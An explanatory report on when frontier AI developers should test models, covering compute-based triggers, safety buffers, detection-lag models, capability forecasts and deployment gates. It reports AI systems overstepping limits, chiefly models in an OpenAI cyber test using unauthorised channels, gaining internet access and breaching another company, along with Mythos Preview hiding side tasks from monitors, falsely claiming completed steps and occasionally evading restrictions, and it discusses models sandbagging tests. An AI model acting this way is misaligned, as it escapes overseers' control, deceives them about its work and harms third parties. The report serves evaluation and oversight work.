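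The estimate for algorithms is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times, and its data ended before developers began to train models heavily with reinforcement learning. With fivefold growth in physical compute, this interval gives a G of 9 to 26. Anthropic uses a growth rate of 9 in its 2026 policy, from threefold growth in compute and a threefold gain from algorithms, but only as an illustration.

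| Yearly growth in effective compute | Months to a twofold increase | Months to a fourfold increase | Months to a sixfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 3.8 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| 15-fold | 3.1 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| 30-fold | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| 81-fold | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Because each interval depends on the logarithm of the growth rate, doubling that rate from 15 to 30 shortens the interval by only a fifth. The choice of multiple matters more. At any growth rate, OpenAI's original rule called for tests about two and a half times as often as Google DeepMind's.

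With three-month testing intervals, the compute thresholds mattered mainly when a company made a sudden jump in effective compute, because during steady growth the time limit would normally have come first. Under Anthropic's first policy, effective compute would have had to grow 256-fold a year to reach the fourfold threshold within three months. For Google DeepMind's sixfold threshold, the figure is nearly 1,300-fold. After Anthropic moved to six months, its two conditions fell due at almost the same time, because 16-fold yearly growth produces a fourfold increase in exactly half a year.

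A developer's compute normally jumps each time it starts a new run. If a run uses ten times the computation of the last tested model, with the same methods, the fourfold rule requires a test 40% of the way through, and the sixfold rule requires one at 60%. The twofold rule requires three, at 20%, 40% and 80%. A calendar rule would require none if the run finished within the interval.

The last row of the table comes from Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The company would treat a doubling of the rate of AI progress as one sign that AI was dramatically speeding up its own development, if the automation of research was a plausible cause. In its example, effective compute then grows 81-fold a year instead of ninefold, so six months between Risk Reports would cover a ninefold increase instead of a threefold one. Anthropic might catch the difference in its separate analyses of individual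 models, but the regular schedule would not shorten automatically.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

All these figures assume that a more capable model has more effective compute, and that the developer can detect the increase. GPT-5 is a good test of this. Epoch AI argued in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 scored higher. It attributed this to OpenAI getting better returns from post-training, especially reinforcement learning, than from more pre-training. OpenAI has not published the compute for either model, so this is an estimate.

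If Epoch AI is right that physical compute went down with GPT-5, a trigger based on physical compute would not have required a test of the model.

With effective compute, whether a test is due depends on the efficiency factor. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-5 used half as much computation as GPT-4.5. OpenAI's original twofold rule would have required a test if its methods had become at least four times as efficient. The threshold would have been eight times under Anthropic's fourfold rule and twelve times under Google DeepMind's sixfold rule. A tenfold gain would therefore have required a test under OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules but not under Google DeepMind's.

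OpenAI could have reached different factors for the same model, depending on how it measured performance. Reinforcement learning makes a model better at solving problems without necessarily making it better at predicting ordinary text. A factor based on loss might barely reflect the improvement, while one based on difficult coding and science questions might be large. The second is the better indicator of danger, but a developer has to test the model to calculate it, even though the factor is meant to help decide whether to test. The factor then adds little to what the developer has learned from the test scores.

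A time-based rule would not necessarily have required a test between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 either. OpenAI released the models a little over five months apart, in late February and early August 2025. A three-month rule would have required a test in that time, but a six-month rule might not have, depending on the date of GPT-4.5's last full test.

In practice, OpenAI had dropped its twofold rule that April and tested GPT-5 because it planned to release the model. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI deployed it with the safeguards for its "High" level of biological and chemical capability. The release trigger therefore led to testing that a compute trigger might not have. It would have been less useful for an equally capable model that OpenAI never meant to release.

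### What training compute leaves out

The computation used in reinforcement learning is hard to count, because generating the model's attempts can take far more of it than updating the weights. A company that counts only the updates may therefore report a much smaller run than one that counts everything. A sensible rule would include the attempts, but even a full count can understate how much a model's capabilities have grown. A reinforcement learning phase that adds 1% to the computation of a huge pre-training run might make the model much better at hacking, yet it would hardly count toward the increase that a fourfold rule requires.

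Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may bring the small model close to the larger one's ability with a hundredth of the computation. A testing trigger based on compute may therefore miss it. If the developer fully tested the large model last month, a missed trigger does limited harm, since the small model is unlikely to be more capable. However, the small model may be cheap enough for an attacker to run thousands of copies, or the developer may want to publish its weights. The problem is worse when the larger model belongs to another company and the developer has no test results for it. The developer should disregard the compute figure and compare the small model's scores with those of models it has tested.

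The formula leaves out inference-time computation, the computing power a model uses to produce an answer. Yet it strongly affected results on AISI's practice network, where an attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, an attempt that uses all of them costs $1,000. If the price falls to $1 per million, many more people can afford such an attempt, even though the developer's effective compute has not changed. A developer could add a trigger for this by choosing a dollar budget that a plausible attacker might spend, and testing again when that budget buys several times as many tokens.

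Anthropic's old six-month rule for fine-tuning and elicitation was a rough way of covering these gains, and few companies have found a better one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies on how they account for improvements after training. No company scored more than 50%, and seven scored 10% or less. Under their standard, a company should set a margin based on how fast past improvements came, and a different margin for reasoning models, because users can often increase those models' abilities by spending more on inference.

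### Measuring ability directly

If the efficiency factor depends on test scores, a developer could set the interval in scores directly. It could, for example, use a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on one scale.

To replace a fourfold rule, a developer would work out how many points its past models usually gained on the index with each fourfold increase in effective compute, then run a new full test after a gain of that size. The index would reflect gains from reinforcement learning and distillation, and outsiders could calculate it for any model they could use.

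A testing trigger based on a general capability index would be less precise than it looks. Suppose a 10-point rise triggers a test and each model's score has a standard error of 3 points. The difference between two models' scores then has a standard error of about 4 points, so a true gain of 10 could easily appear as 6 and fail to trigger a test. A general index also averages over subjects, so a model that had improved only at hacking might gain very little on it.

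Proxy tests in each dangerous area avoid the averaging, and they are easy enough to run that a developer can use them on every checkpoint. Google DeepMind's alert levels work this way. But proxy test scores, like any scores, can be too low. The developer may fail to draw out the model's full capabilities, or the model may underperform on purpose, whereas it cannot lower the amount of computation that went into it.

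Another advantage of physical compute is that the developer knows roughly how much a run will use before it starts. The developer can tell evaluators months ahead that a run will pass four times the previous model's total in, say, the second week of May. No score can give that much notice, so compute is best used to schedule tests during large runs. Developers should not use it to exempt a model from testing, which could have happened with GPT-5. Scores are better for deciding whether a small run, a distilled model or an update needs the full evaluation, with a maximum interval between full evaluations in case the scores miss something.

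### How one assessment scored the companies

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI also scored companies' commitments on how often to evaluate their models. To get a full score, a company must promise to repeat its evaluations with the strongest available elicitation, set their frequency by both time and progress in scaling (such as effective compute), and justify that frequency.

The criterion makes up 25% of the score for monitoring capabilities and, after the study's other weights are applied, 1.25% of a company's total score. The table shows the results alongside those for elicitation, which measure how well a company supports the claim that its methods would match an attacker's efforts.

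| Company | Evaluation frequency | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% | 75% |
| Naver | 90% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% |
| G42 | 50% | 50% |
| Magic | 50% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 90% |
| Meta | 0% | 50% |
| Amazon | 0% | 25% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% |

Six companies scored zero on frequency, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. METR counts those three among the nine companies whose policies address when to evaluate. The two results are compatible because METR recorded whether a policy addressed timing at all, while Stelling and colleagues looked for a regular schedule. Under their criterion, a promise to test every model before release scores zero, even if the company releases a model every month.

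The frequency score should be read alongside the elicitation score, as Naver and OpenAI show. Naver promises a test every three months, or whenever performance increases sixfold, but does not say how hard it will try to bring out a model's abilities. Its sixfold threshold is also unclear, since a model that scores 20% on a test cannot improve sixfold. OpenAI has the best elicitation score but no schedule. OpenAI's policy is probably more likely to find a dangerous ability in a model that is about to be released, while Naver's is probably more likely to require a test of a model that has not changed for a year.

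Anthropic received its perfect score for the fourfold and six-month rule, which it has since abandoned. The company released version 3 of its policy while Stelling and colleagues were finishing their study. The new version should score lower under the same criterion, because its fixed interval applies to reports and it has no interval based on scaling.

Testing schedules carry little weight in the total score, so they have little effect on the overall ranking. If OpenAI adopted a schedule that earned full marks, its total would rise from 33% to about 34%, level with Anthropic's. The study also measures only what companies have written down, and they may test more or less often than their scores suggest.

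## Safety buffers and the delay before a danger is noticed

A developer that tests at intervals can miss the moment when a model reaches the alarm level, the result at which the developer has promised to act. Suppose a model scores just under that level, and the next test is due once effective compute has grown fourfold. By then the model may be well past the alarm level, and it will improve further while evaluators run the test and analyse the results. If the developer has not yet built the safeguards that the result calls for, the model will keep improving while they are built.

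The safety buffer has to cover all of these gains, so that a model that narrowly passed one test is still not dangerous by the time the next result is in and the safeguards are ready.

### How large the buffer has to be

A developer can express the buffer, B, as a ratio of effective compute. With a buffer of 6, a model at the alarm level would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

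In the worst case, the last test found a model with effective compute C just below the alarm level. The next test falls due at r × C, where r is the testing interval as a multiple. With G again as the yearly growth factor and g = ln(G), effective compute grows by a factor of exp(gt) in t years. The evaluation takes d years and the safeguards take another m years, so effective compute reaches C × r × exp(g(d + m)) before the safeguards are in place. The buffer therefore has to be at least:

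B = r × exp(g(d + m))

Suppose the interval is fourfold and growth is 15-fold per year, which corresponds to a g of about 2.71. If the evaluation takes four weeks and the safeguards take three months, d + m is about 0.33 years. The exponential is about 2.4, so B is about 9.7. If the developer stops scaling as soon as the test is due and doesn't resume until the safeguards are ready, B is only 4.

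These inputs are illustrative, but they show how much depends on when scaling stops. The table varies the growth rate and keeps the fourfold interval and the delays the same.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Buffer if scaling stops when the test is due | Buffer if scaling stops when results arrive | Buffer if scaling continues until safeguards are ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 4.0 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
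| 15-fold | 4.0 | 4.9 | 9.7 |
| 30-fold | 4.0 | 5.2 | 12.2 |
| 81-fold | 4.0 | 5.6 | 16.8 |

A developer that doesn't want to stop can still reduce the buffer it needs by testing more often or preparing safeguards sooner. At 15-fold growth, testing after every doubling would cut B from 9.7 to 4.8. Building the safeguards in one month instead of three would cut it to 6.2, and having them ready before the test would cut it to 4.9.

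The alternative is a large buffer, which makes alarms go off early. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it takes about ten months to grow 9.7-fold, so the alarm could go off ten months before the model would be dangerous. A company that has to halt at that point loses most of a year, which gives it a strong reason to argue that the alarm was false.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In its first policy, Anthropic made its sixfold buffer larger than its fourfold testing interval so that training could safely continue during an evaluation. The policy required a pause if a test showed warning signs and the safeguards were not ready, so the buffer didn't have to cover the time needed to build them.

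If evaluations take four weeks, a buffer of 6 is large enough for that purpose at every growth rate in the table. It would allow nearly eight weeks between a test's due date and the pause at 15-fold growth, and just under five weeks at 81-fold growth. It would not be enough at any of these rates for a company that kept scaling while it built the safeguards.

However, compute accumulates much faster during a run than these yearly rates suggest. Suppose a run lasts 100 days and uses ten times the effective compute of the last tested model. It would reach four times that model's effective compute on day 40. A four-week evaluation started then would end on day 68, at 6.8 times, but the buffer would run out on day 60. The developer would have to pause then without a result, or start the evaluation earlier.

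Anthropic also planned for the possibility that the buffer was wrong. If an alarm proved too cautious, the company would write new tests and update its policy before continuing. If a model had already passed the dangerous level during training, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them. If a released model turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown, the company would stop offering it to new customers while assessing existing uses. Anthropic suggested that more dangerous models might need a test after every doubling, or a larger buffer.

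The hardest part is knowing how large a buffer a test provides. That depends on how much effective compute separates a warning sign from the dangerous ability, which a developer can't observe until some model has that ability. It is therefore unsurprising that Anthropic later admitted it could not predict its buffer with confidence.

Weak elicitation also uses up part of the buffer. Under the 2023 policy, a model counted as dangerous if further work could make it dangerous for less than 1% of its training cost, since someone who stole the model could afford that work. If the evaluators' methods miss improvements worth a doubling of effective compute, the buffer has to be twice as large. In the example, B would rise from 9.7 to about 19.

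### When a test misses the danger

The formula also assumes that a test never misses the danger. If one test misses it and the next detects it, the testing interval counts twice, and the buffer in the example rises to about 39.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled how such misses affect what evaluators know. They place all dangers on one scale of severity, y, and assume evaluators can order their tests along it. A model's true level at time t is yₜ, which rises as AI improves. They also assume that tests may miss an ability the model has but never detect one it lacks. The evaluators' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which any test has detected an ability.

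The main variable is the sensitivity of the tests at each level, k(y). It is high where evaluators have many good tests and low where they have few. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level y is:

P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ k(u) du), integrated from y to yₜ

The estimate can be as low as y only if every test between y and the true level, yₜ, has missed. When sensitivity, k, is the same at all levels, the estimate eventually averages about 1/k below the true level. The chance that evaluators have noticed the model crossing a threshold y* is 1 − exp(−k(yₜ − y*)). Once the model is one level past the threshold, that chance is 39% if k is 0.5 and 86% if k is 2.

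Bova and colleagues use these quantities to distinguish two kinds of failure. Bias is the gap between the estimated and the true level of danger at a given moment. Lag is the time between when the model crosses a threshold and when the estimate crosses it.

In the simplest example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and the true danger rises by one level per time step. The average lag is 0.5 steps with a sensitive set of tests and 1.5 steps with a set a quarter as sensitive. Even the weaker set misses the crossing altogether less than 10% of the time, because its tests continue at every level.

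Bova and colleagues then cut the sensitivity sharply above level 6, as might happen if evaluators ran out of money for harder tests. The weaker set misses the crossing 40% of the time, yet its average lag falls to 1.27 steps because the average includes only the crossings that evaluators detect. A short average lag can therefore result from missed crossings, so evaluators should report it with the chance of a miss.

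Reducing bias in the danger estimate and reducing the lag in detecting a crossing require tests at different levels. If evaluators put nearly all their effort into levels above 6, they badly underestimate the danger as the model approaches the threshold. Sensitive tests correct the estimate quickly once the model reaches level 6, so the lag grows by only about one step, but the developer gets almost no warning beforehand. If evaluators concentrate on lower levels instead, their estimate stays accurate for longer, but they would probably miss the crossing of a higher threshold. In one such example, the chance of missing it exceeds 80%.

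The simulation of competition starts with heavy spending on new tests, which then falls quickly as the rewards for releasing models grow. The bias in the estimates shrinks at first because the early spending paid for tests of dangers that models had not yet reached. Once the models advance beyond those tests, the bias grows suddenly just past the threshold, and evaluators are very unlikely to notice that the models have crossed it. A few years of accurate estimates could therefore make a company or government overconfident. Bova and colleagues assumed the fall in spending, drawing on theories of technology races, so their simulation shows what such a fall would do but is not evidence that competition causes one.

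Evaluators have to build tests for models that don't exist yet, without knowing how fast progress will be. If they extrapolate from past estimates that were too low, they aim the new tests too low as well, and the errors accumulate. If danger starts to rise faster, evaluators who trust the old trend will notice late. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the estimated frontier and tests of more severe dangers. They also warn that starting late leaves evaluators less time to build the tests and less evidence about where to aim them.

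Nobody can yet put real numbers into the model. Bova and colleagues found no straightforward way to infer the tests' sensitivity from published evaluations. The model's single scale also leaves out dangers that come from a combination of abilities, such as long-term planning together with deception. Excluding false alarms simplifies the mathematics but removes one of the main reasons a company might dismiss a warning. The model's lag ends when a test detects the crossing, so a developer would still have to allow time for analysis and for building safeguards, as the buffer formula does.

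### Forecasting when to test next

A developer that tests at a fixed interval treats every fourfold increase as equally risky. If it could forecast when a model will reach a threshold, it could test most carefully around that point.

To make such a forecast, the developer tests a series of smaller models, fits a curve to their scores, and finds the training compute at which the curve reaches the threshold. The curve is usually S-shaped, because a score cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose a model trained with 10²³ FLOP scores 10% on a hacking test, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 20%, and the threshold is 50%. A standard S-curve through these points reaches 50% at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the second model had scored 23% instead, the curve would reach 50% at about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a third as much.

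METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for developers whose models are well behind the frontier. The developer sets threshold scores on cheap benchmarks of general ability, biology, hacking and AI research, keeping them conservatively below what leading models achieved in early 2024. It forecasts how much training compute its models would need to exceed these thresholds, and discusses its scores and forecasts with an outside auditor every three to six months. Once a model exceeds any threshold, the developer runs full evaluations and repeats them after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months.

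From then on, the developer also needs a "pre-scaleup safety case" before it trains its leading models further. This is a written argument, based on test results and scaling curves, that the next increase will not take the model past a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards. A third party must approve it. The developer must also halt frontier development if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security matches the model's abilities. If security is the only missing safeguard, that deadline limits d + m to four weeks, so a buffer of about 4.9 would be enough at 15-fold growth.

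Forecasting works better for developers behind the frontier, because they can compare their own curve with the scores of stronger models that others have already released. The leading developers have to extrapolate beyond every model they can test. METR cautions that the template's measures for frontier models may not be adequate for the most advanced developers.

### How well the forecasts do

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods on past data from 38 models. The methods' typical errors on frontier models ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points. The best method started from a model's release date and first predicted its general ability, then its score on a particular benchmark. The best method that started from training compute had a typical error of 10.5 points. Some of the forecasts looked only two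 months ahead, so these results are little evidence of how well the methods work over a year.

Elicitation affected the forecasts more than the choice of forecasting method did. With a simple scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. The best public scaffold reached 62%. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that models would reach 90% on this benchmark around March 2026 with strong elicitation, but not until January 2028 with weak elicitation. A developer that forecasts from weakly elicited scores could therefore schedule a test almost two years late.

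The forecast for RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, was even more uncertain. The best guess for when a model would match the expert baseline was December 2026, but the 95% confidence interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to schedule an evaluation by. The forecasts also relied mostly on models from before developers began training models to reason at length, so Pimpale and colleagues warned that progress might be faster than forecast.

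Forecasts from smaller models often fail for a simpler reason. On a hard test the small models all score close to zero, so many different curves fit the data equally well. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, addressed this by giving the models help. They showed a model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, and measured how accuracy rose with the amount of help. Leaving aside a floor and a ceiling on the score, their curve has the form:

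accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

Here σ is the S-curve, C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, and the β terms are constants fitted to the data. More help has a similar effect to more compute, so the researchers can use small models with help to learn about large models without it. To make the forecast, they enter the large model's compute and set H to zero.

One test of the new method used a series of models trained with the same recipe. The largest was trained with 10²³ FLOP and scored 25.9% on a set of school mathematics problems. The method predicted that score to within 3 points using only models trained with at most a thousandth of that compute. A standard curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models with a tenth of the compute only reduced the error to 12 points. Underestimating a dangerous capability in this way would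 lead to the next test being scheduled too late. The new method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across this series and several families of released models, on three benchmarks.

This is the most encouraging recent evidence for forecasting, but it comes from mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and van Adrichem and colleagues did not try the method on safety evaluations. The method also requires a correct solution to each problem, which testers would have to write. For a biological weapon, such a solution would itself be dangerous, and for a new kind of cyberattack, it might not exist. In the series of models trained with one recipe, repeating the small training runs reduced the average error from 10.2 points with only the original run at each size to 3.3 points when most sizes had three runs.

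However, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that only a minority of standard curves extrapolate reliably from one scale to another. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can make models with similar training compute perform very differently, so a forecast based on compute alone can fail for the same reason as a compute trigger.

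### Sudden jumps

Some researchers doubt that better curves can solve the problem, because certain abilities seem to appear suddenly at scale. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that smaller models all perform alike before such a jump, so their scores can't be used to predict it. A buffer of any fixed size could then fail, because a model might go from harmless to dangerous between two tests.

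Others reply that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the test, a problem Hillebrandt also recognised. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes both positions. Two studies from 2022 found that the abilities of small models did not predict those of large ones. Later work attributed this to the choice of metric and successfully predicted large models' abilities.

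AISI's 32-step practice network shows how large such a jump can be when the underlying ability improves gradually. Suppose a model must succeed at every step and has the same chance of success at each. At 90% per step, it completes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 95%, it does so 19% of the time, and at 98%, 52%.

This answers part of the objection. A developer can forecast the success rate per step, which changes smoothly, and calculate the chance of a complete attack from it. But an attacker cares about completed attacks, so the danger can still rise very quickly, and the buffer has to allow for that. The calculation also fails if one step is much harder than the rest and no small model has managed it. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest hints could help with such tasks. Evaluators could replay the first part of a successful attempt and let a weaker model finish it. Doing this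 many times would be expensive, since they estimate one full attempt on AISI's network costs $3,000 to $5,000.

Forecasts based on time don't require a series of small models, but they depend on the trend continuing. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extrapolated the trend in the length of tasks that models can complete to set an upper bound on what OpenAI might develop in the next six months. It then considered whether a model at that bound could pose the threats it was concerned about. If the bound holds, this gives the developer time to prepare before a dangerous model exists.

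AISI's estimates for cyber tasks show how quickly such a trend can become outdated. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The later figure is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. After six months, models would handle tasks 1.7 times as long at the November rate and 2.4 times as long at the February rate.

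Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend. A developer that had postponed a cyber test because of either forecast would have tested too late. It is safer to use forecasts to bring tests forward than to postpone them, while keeping a fixed maximum interval between tests, as in METR's template.

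## Gates and the steps that must wait for results

Even a well-timed evaluation can change nothing if the developer goes ahead before the results are in. A gate is a rule that the developer may not take a named step until evaluation results are in and someone has judged them acceptable.

### The four parts of a gate

A complete gate specifies the step it blocks, the evidence required, who decides, and what happens if the evidence is missing. The last part is easy to leave out, but it matters whenever a test breaks, runs late or gives an unclear result.

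A rule that OpenAI announced in August 2026 has all four parts. The company monitors its most capable models during training and tests, and the monitoring system sends a top-priority alert if it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. To let the model continue, the safety, security and research teams must establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they haven't confirmed a violation.

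Gates also differ in force. A binding gate stops the step until the decision-maker approves it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model at the "High" level, and during development too for a model at the "Critical" level. However, OpenAI itself decides which level a model has reached and whether the safeguards are sufficient, so the gate binds the company's staff more than its leaders.

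With an advisory gate, evaluators make a recommendation that the developer may ignore. OpenAI proposed such a gate in June 2026, in a policy blueprint quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The US government's CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models and could recommend mitigations, but could not stop a deployment.

A report written after a step has been taken cannot block that step. Anthropic gave its employees an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and published its *System Card* (2026) for the model six weeks later, on 7 April. The report could not prevent anything the model did in those six weeks. Such a report can still improve later decisions, and Anthropic said it would use the findings when releasing future models.

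In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve company policies, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, which don't cover harm a model could do before its release.

### Where a gate can stand

A developer can place a gate before any of six steps.

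| Step that has to wait | What the evidence must show | Whether the developer can undo the step |
|---|---|---|
| Running a risky test | The test environment can contain the model | It can stop the test, but not reverse harm outside the company |
| Continuing training | Security and the model's behaviour are good enough for a more capable version | Yes, by returning to an earlier checkpoint |
| Internal deployment | The model will not abuse the access employees give it | Mostly, by withdrawing the model |
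| Limited release | The chosen users are trustworthy and the safeguards work | Mostly, by withdrawing access |
| Public release | The safeguards hold against anyone who tries to defeat them | Partly, because many people may already have misused the model |
| Releasing the weights | The model is safe even after users remove its safeguards and train it further | No |

Passing one gate is weak evidence that a model should pass the next, because each step gives the model new access or new users. For example, a model that behaves well with employees may still help a criminal who asks in the right way.

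The difference is greatest between the last two steps, offering a model through the developer's own service and publishing its weights. The developer can switch off a hosted model but can't recall published weights. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts both steps as deployment, so a policy with a single deployment gate might hold them to the same standard.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, q the chance that the test would reveal it, and H the harm if the developer goes ahead. Let s be the share of that harm that would occur before the developer could undo the step. Waiting for the test is worthwhile if:

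p × q × s × H > cost of the delay

Suppose p is 1%, q is 50%, H is $50 billion, and each week of delay costs $30 million. If the developer wants to publish the weights, s is 1, and the test prevents an expected $250 million of harm, which is more than the $120 million cost of a four-week delay. If the developer instead plans a limited release and would withdraw the model before 5% of the harm had occurred, the expected harm prevented falls to $12.5 million, which would justify a delay of about three days.

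Nobody knows the values of p and H. Even if they were known, the developer would bear the losses from delay, while most of the harm would fall on other people. A company that counted only its own losses would skip worthwhile gates, which is a reason for someone else to decide on irreversible steps.

### The argument that public release is too late

Most of the early debate about gates concerned public release. In July 2026, Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. He argued that a smart misaligned model would already do harm during training or internal evaluations.

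He argues that a model acting on its own needs ability and access to do harm, but not customers. Developers now give models tools and computing power during training, testing and internal use, so a model can have both well before release. A gate at public release would then come after the danger had begun.

The argument is much weaker for misuse, since attackers with few resources usually have to wait for a public release. Hobbhahn's claim holds for misaligned models and for attackers who can steal the weights, but it is too strong for harm in general.

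The Hugging Face breach that same month is the best evidence for his view. It happened while OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI, the main driver was a research model meant only for internal use and similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, gained internet access and entered another company's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week later and has since deactivated the research model.

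A gate at public release would not have stopped this incident, because OpenAI did not intend to release the main model involved. OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. But evaluators often have to reduce safeguards to find out what a model can do, so a test can be more dangerous than ordinary use.

A gate before internal deployment might not have helped either, because the models were taking a test rather than doing everyday work. The missing gate was one that required evidence, before the test began, that the test environment could contain the models.

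Such a gate requires the developer to choose how strong the containment should be before the test has shown how capable the model is. The developer can handle this by assuming the model already has the ability being tested. For example, a test of whether a model can break out of well-defended systems should run in an environment designed to contain a model that can do so.

OpenAI has moved in this direction. In August, it required its strictest security for all work with Astra and all other cyber-related work. It also promised to recommend security controls to outside testers who run riskier evaluations, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By November, OpenAI held that frontier training should have no live internet access and was using teams of its strongest models to try to break out of its research systems.

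Evidence about the model's behaviour can also help. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the breach to test whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but a test modelled on one incident provides weak evidence about other situations, so the result supports relaxing containment slightly, if at all.

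### The cost of stopping earlier

Early gates add cost and delay. OpenAI reported that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring added roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covered. In mid-August, much of its work had yet to move to more secure environments. Some of Astra's evaluations already met the new standards, but a gate before testing can still delay the evidence that later gates require. OpenAI reduced this problem by moving safety and alignment work first.

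Doing without gates also costs money. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, excluding staff time, the two weeks of lost training and other companies' losses. That amount is still probably small compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model, so a company that considered only the cost of investigating would have little reason to stop earlier.

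Another objection is that early checkpoints predict the final model poorly. Mythos Preview's results on AISI's practice network improved between checkpoints, and its behaviour changed too. Nearly all the serious incidents Anthropic saw during internal use involved earlier versions, and the company adjusted training several times in response. An early checkpoint can therefore make the final model look less capable or worse behaved than it is.

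This is a good reason not to approve a public release based on an early test. It is a much weaker objection to a gate before internal deployment, because employees use the early checkpoint itself. The developer needs to know whether that checkpoint is safe to use now, regardless of how the final version behaves. Approval should apply only to that version, and the developer has to test again when it replaces it with a more capable one.

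Repeating every test for each version would take too long, so Anthropic ran only its automated biology tests on several snapshots. It ran the human trials and expert testing on an earlier snapshot without harmlessness safeguards, then used the automated scores to check that this snapshot was about as capable as the released model. The method is sound if the automated scores and the human trial results rise together, but some abilities could improve without affecting the automated scores.

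### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview describes a short gate before internal deployment. Employees could use snapshots of earlier models as soon as tests during training suggested they were ready. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic, for the first time, withheld the model from internal tools that let it act on its own, such as the company's coding assistant. Only a small group had access during a 24-hour testing period.

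Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) carried out about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They ran automated tests of the model's behaviour, including a version that suppressed its awareness of being tested. They checked whether it underperformed on purpose and how well it could evade safeguards. Security staff tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. The team gave it a week's worth of real requests that employees had made to coding agents and monitored its responses. Research leaders reviewed a single recommendation before lifting the block.

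The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and the model refused to help steal weights or keys. But it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have completed steps that it had made up. The team recommended going ahead.

Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, and the review had not caught the most concerning behaviours. Anthropic gave several reasons. Its automated tester struggled to imitate very long working sessions, and many of the worst behaviours were rare. Because only a small group had access, the model was used for fewer kinds of work. The short deadline also encouraged the team to look for the most blatant failures.

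The rarity alone would have made success unlikely. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour, testers need to sample a number of responses equal to about 3 divided by the behaviour's frequency. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's responses, so testers would need at least 30,000 responses to have that chance of seeing one. For clearly dishonest behaviour, which appeared in less than 0.0002% of responses, they would need at least 1.5 million. These figures assume that the test situations resemble real work.

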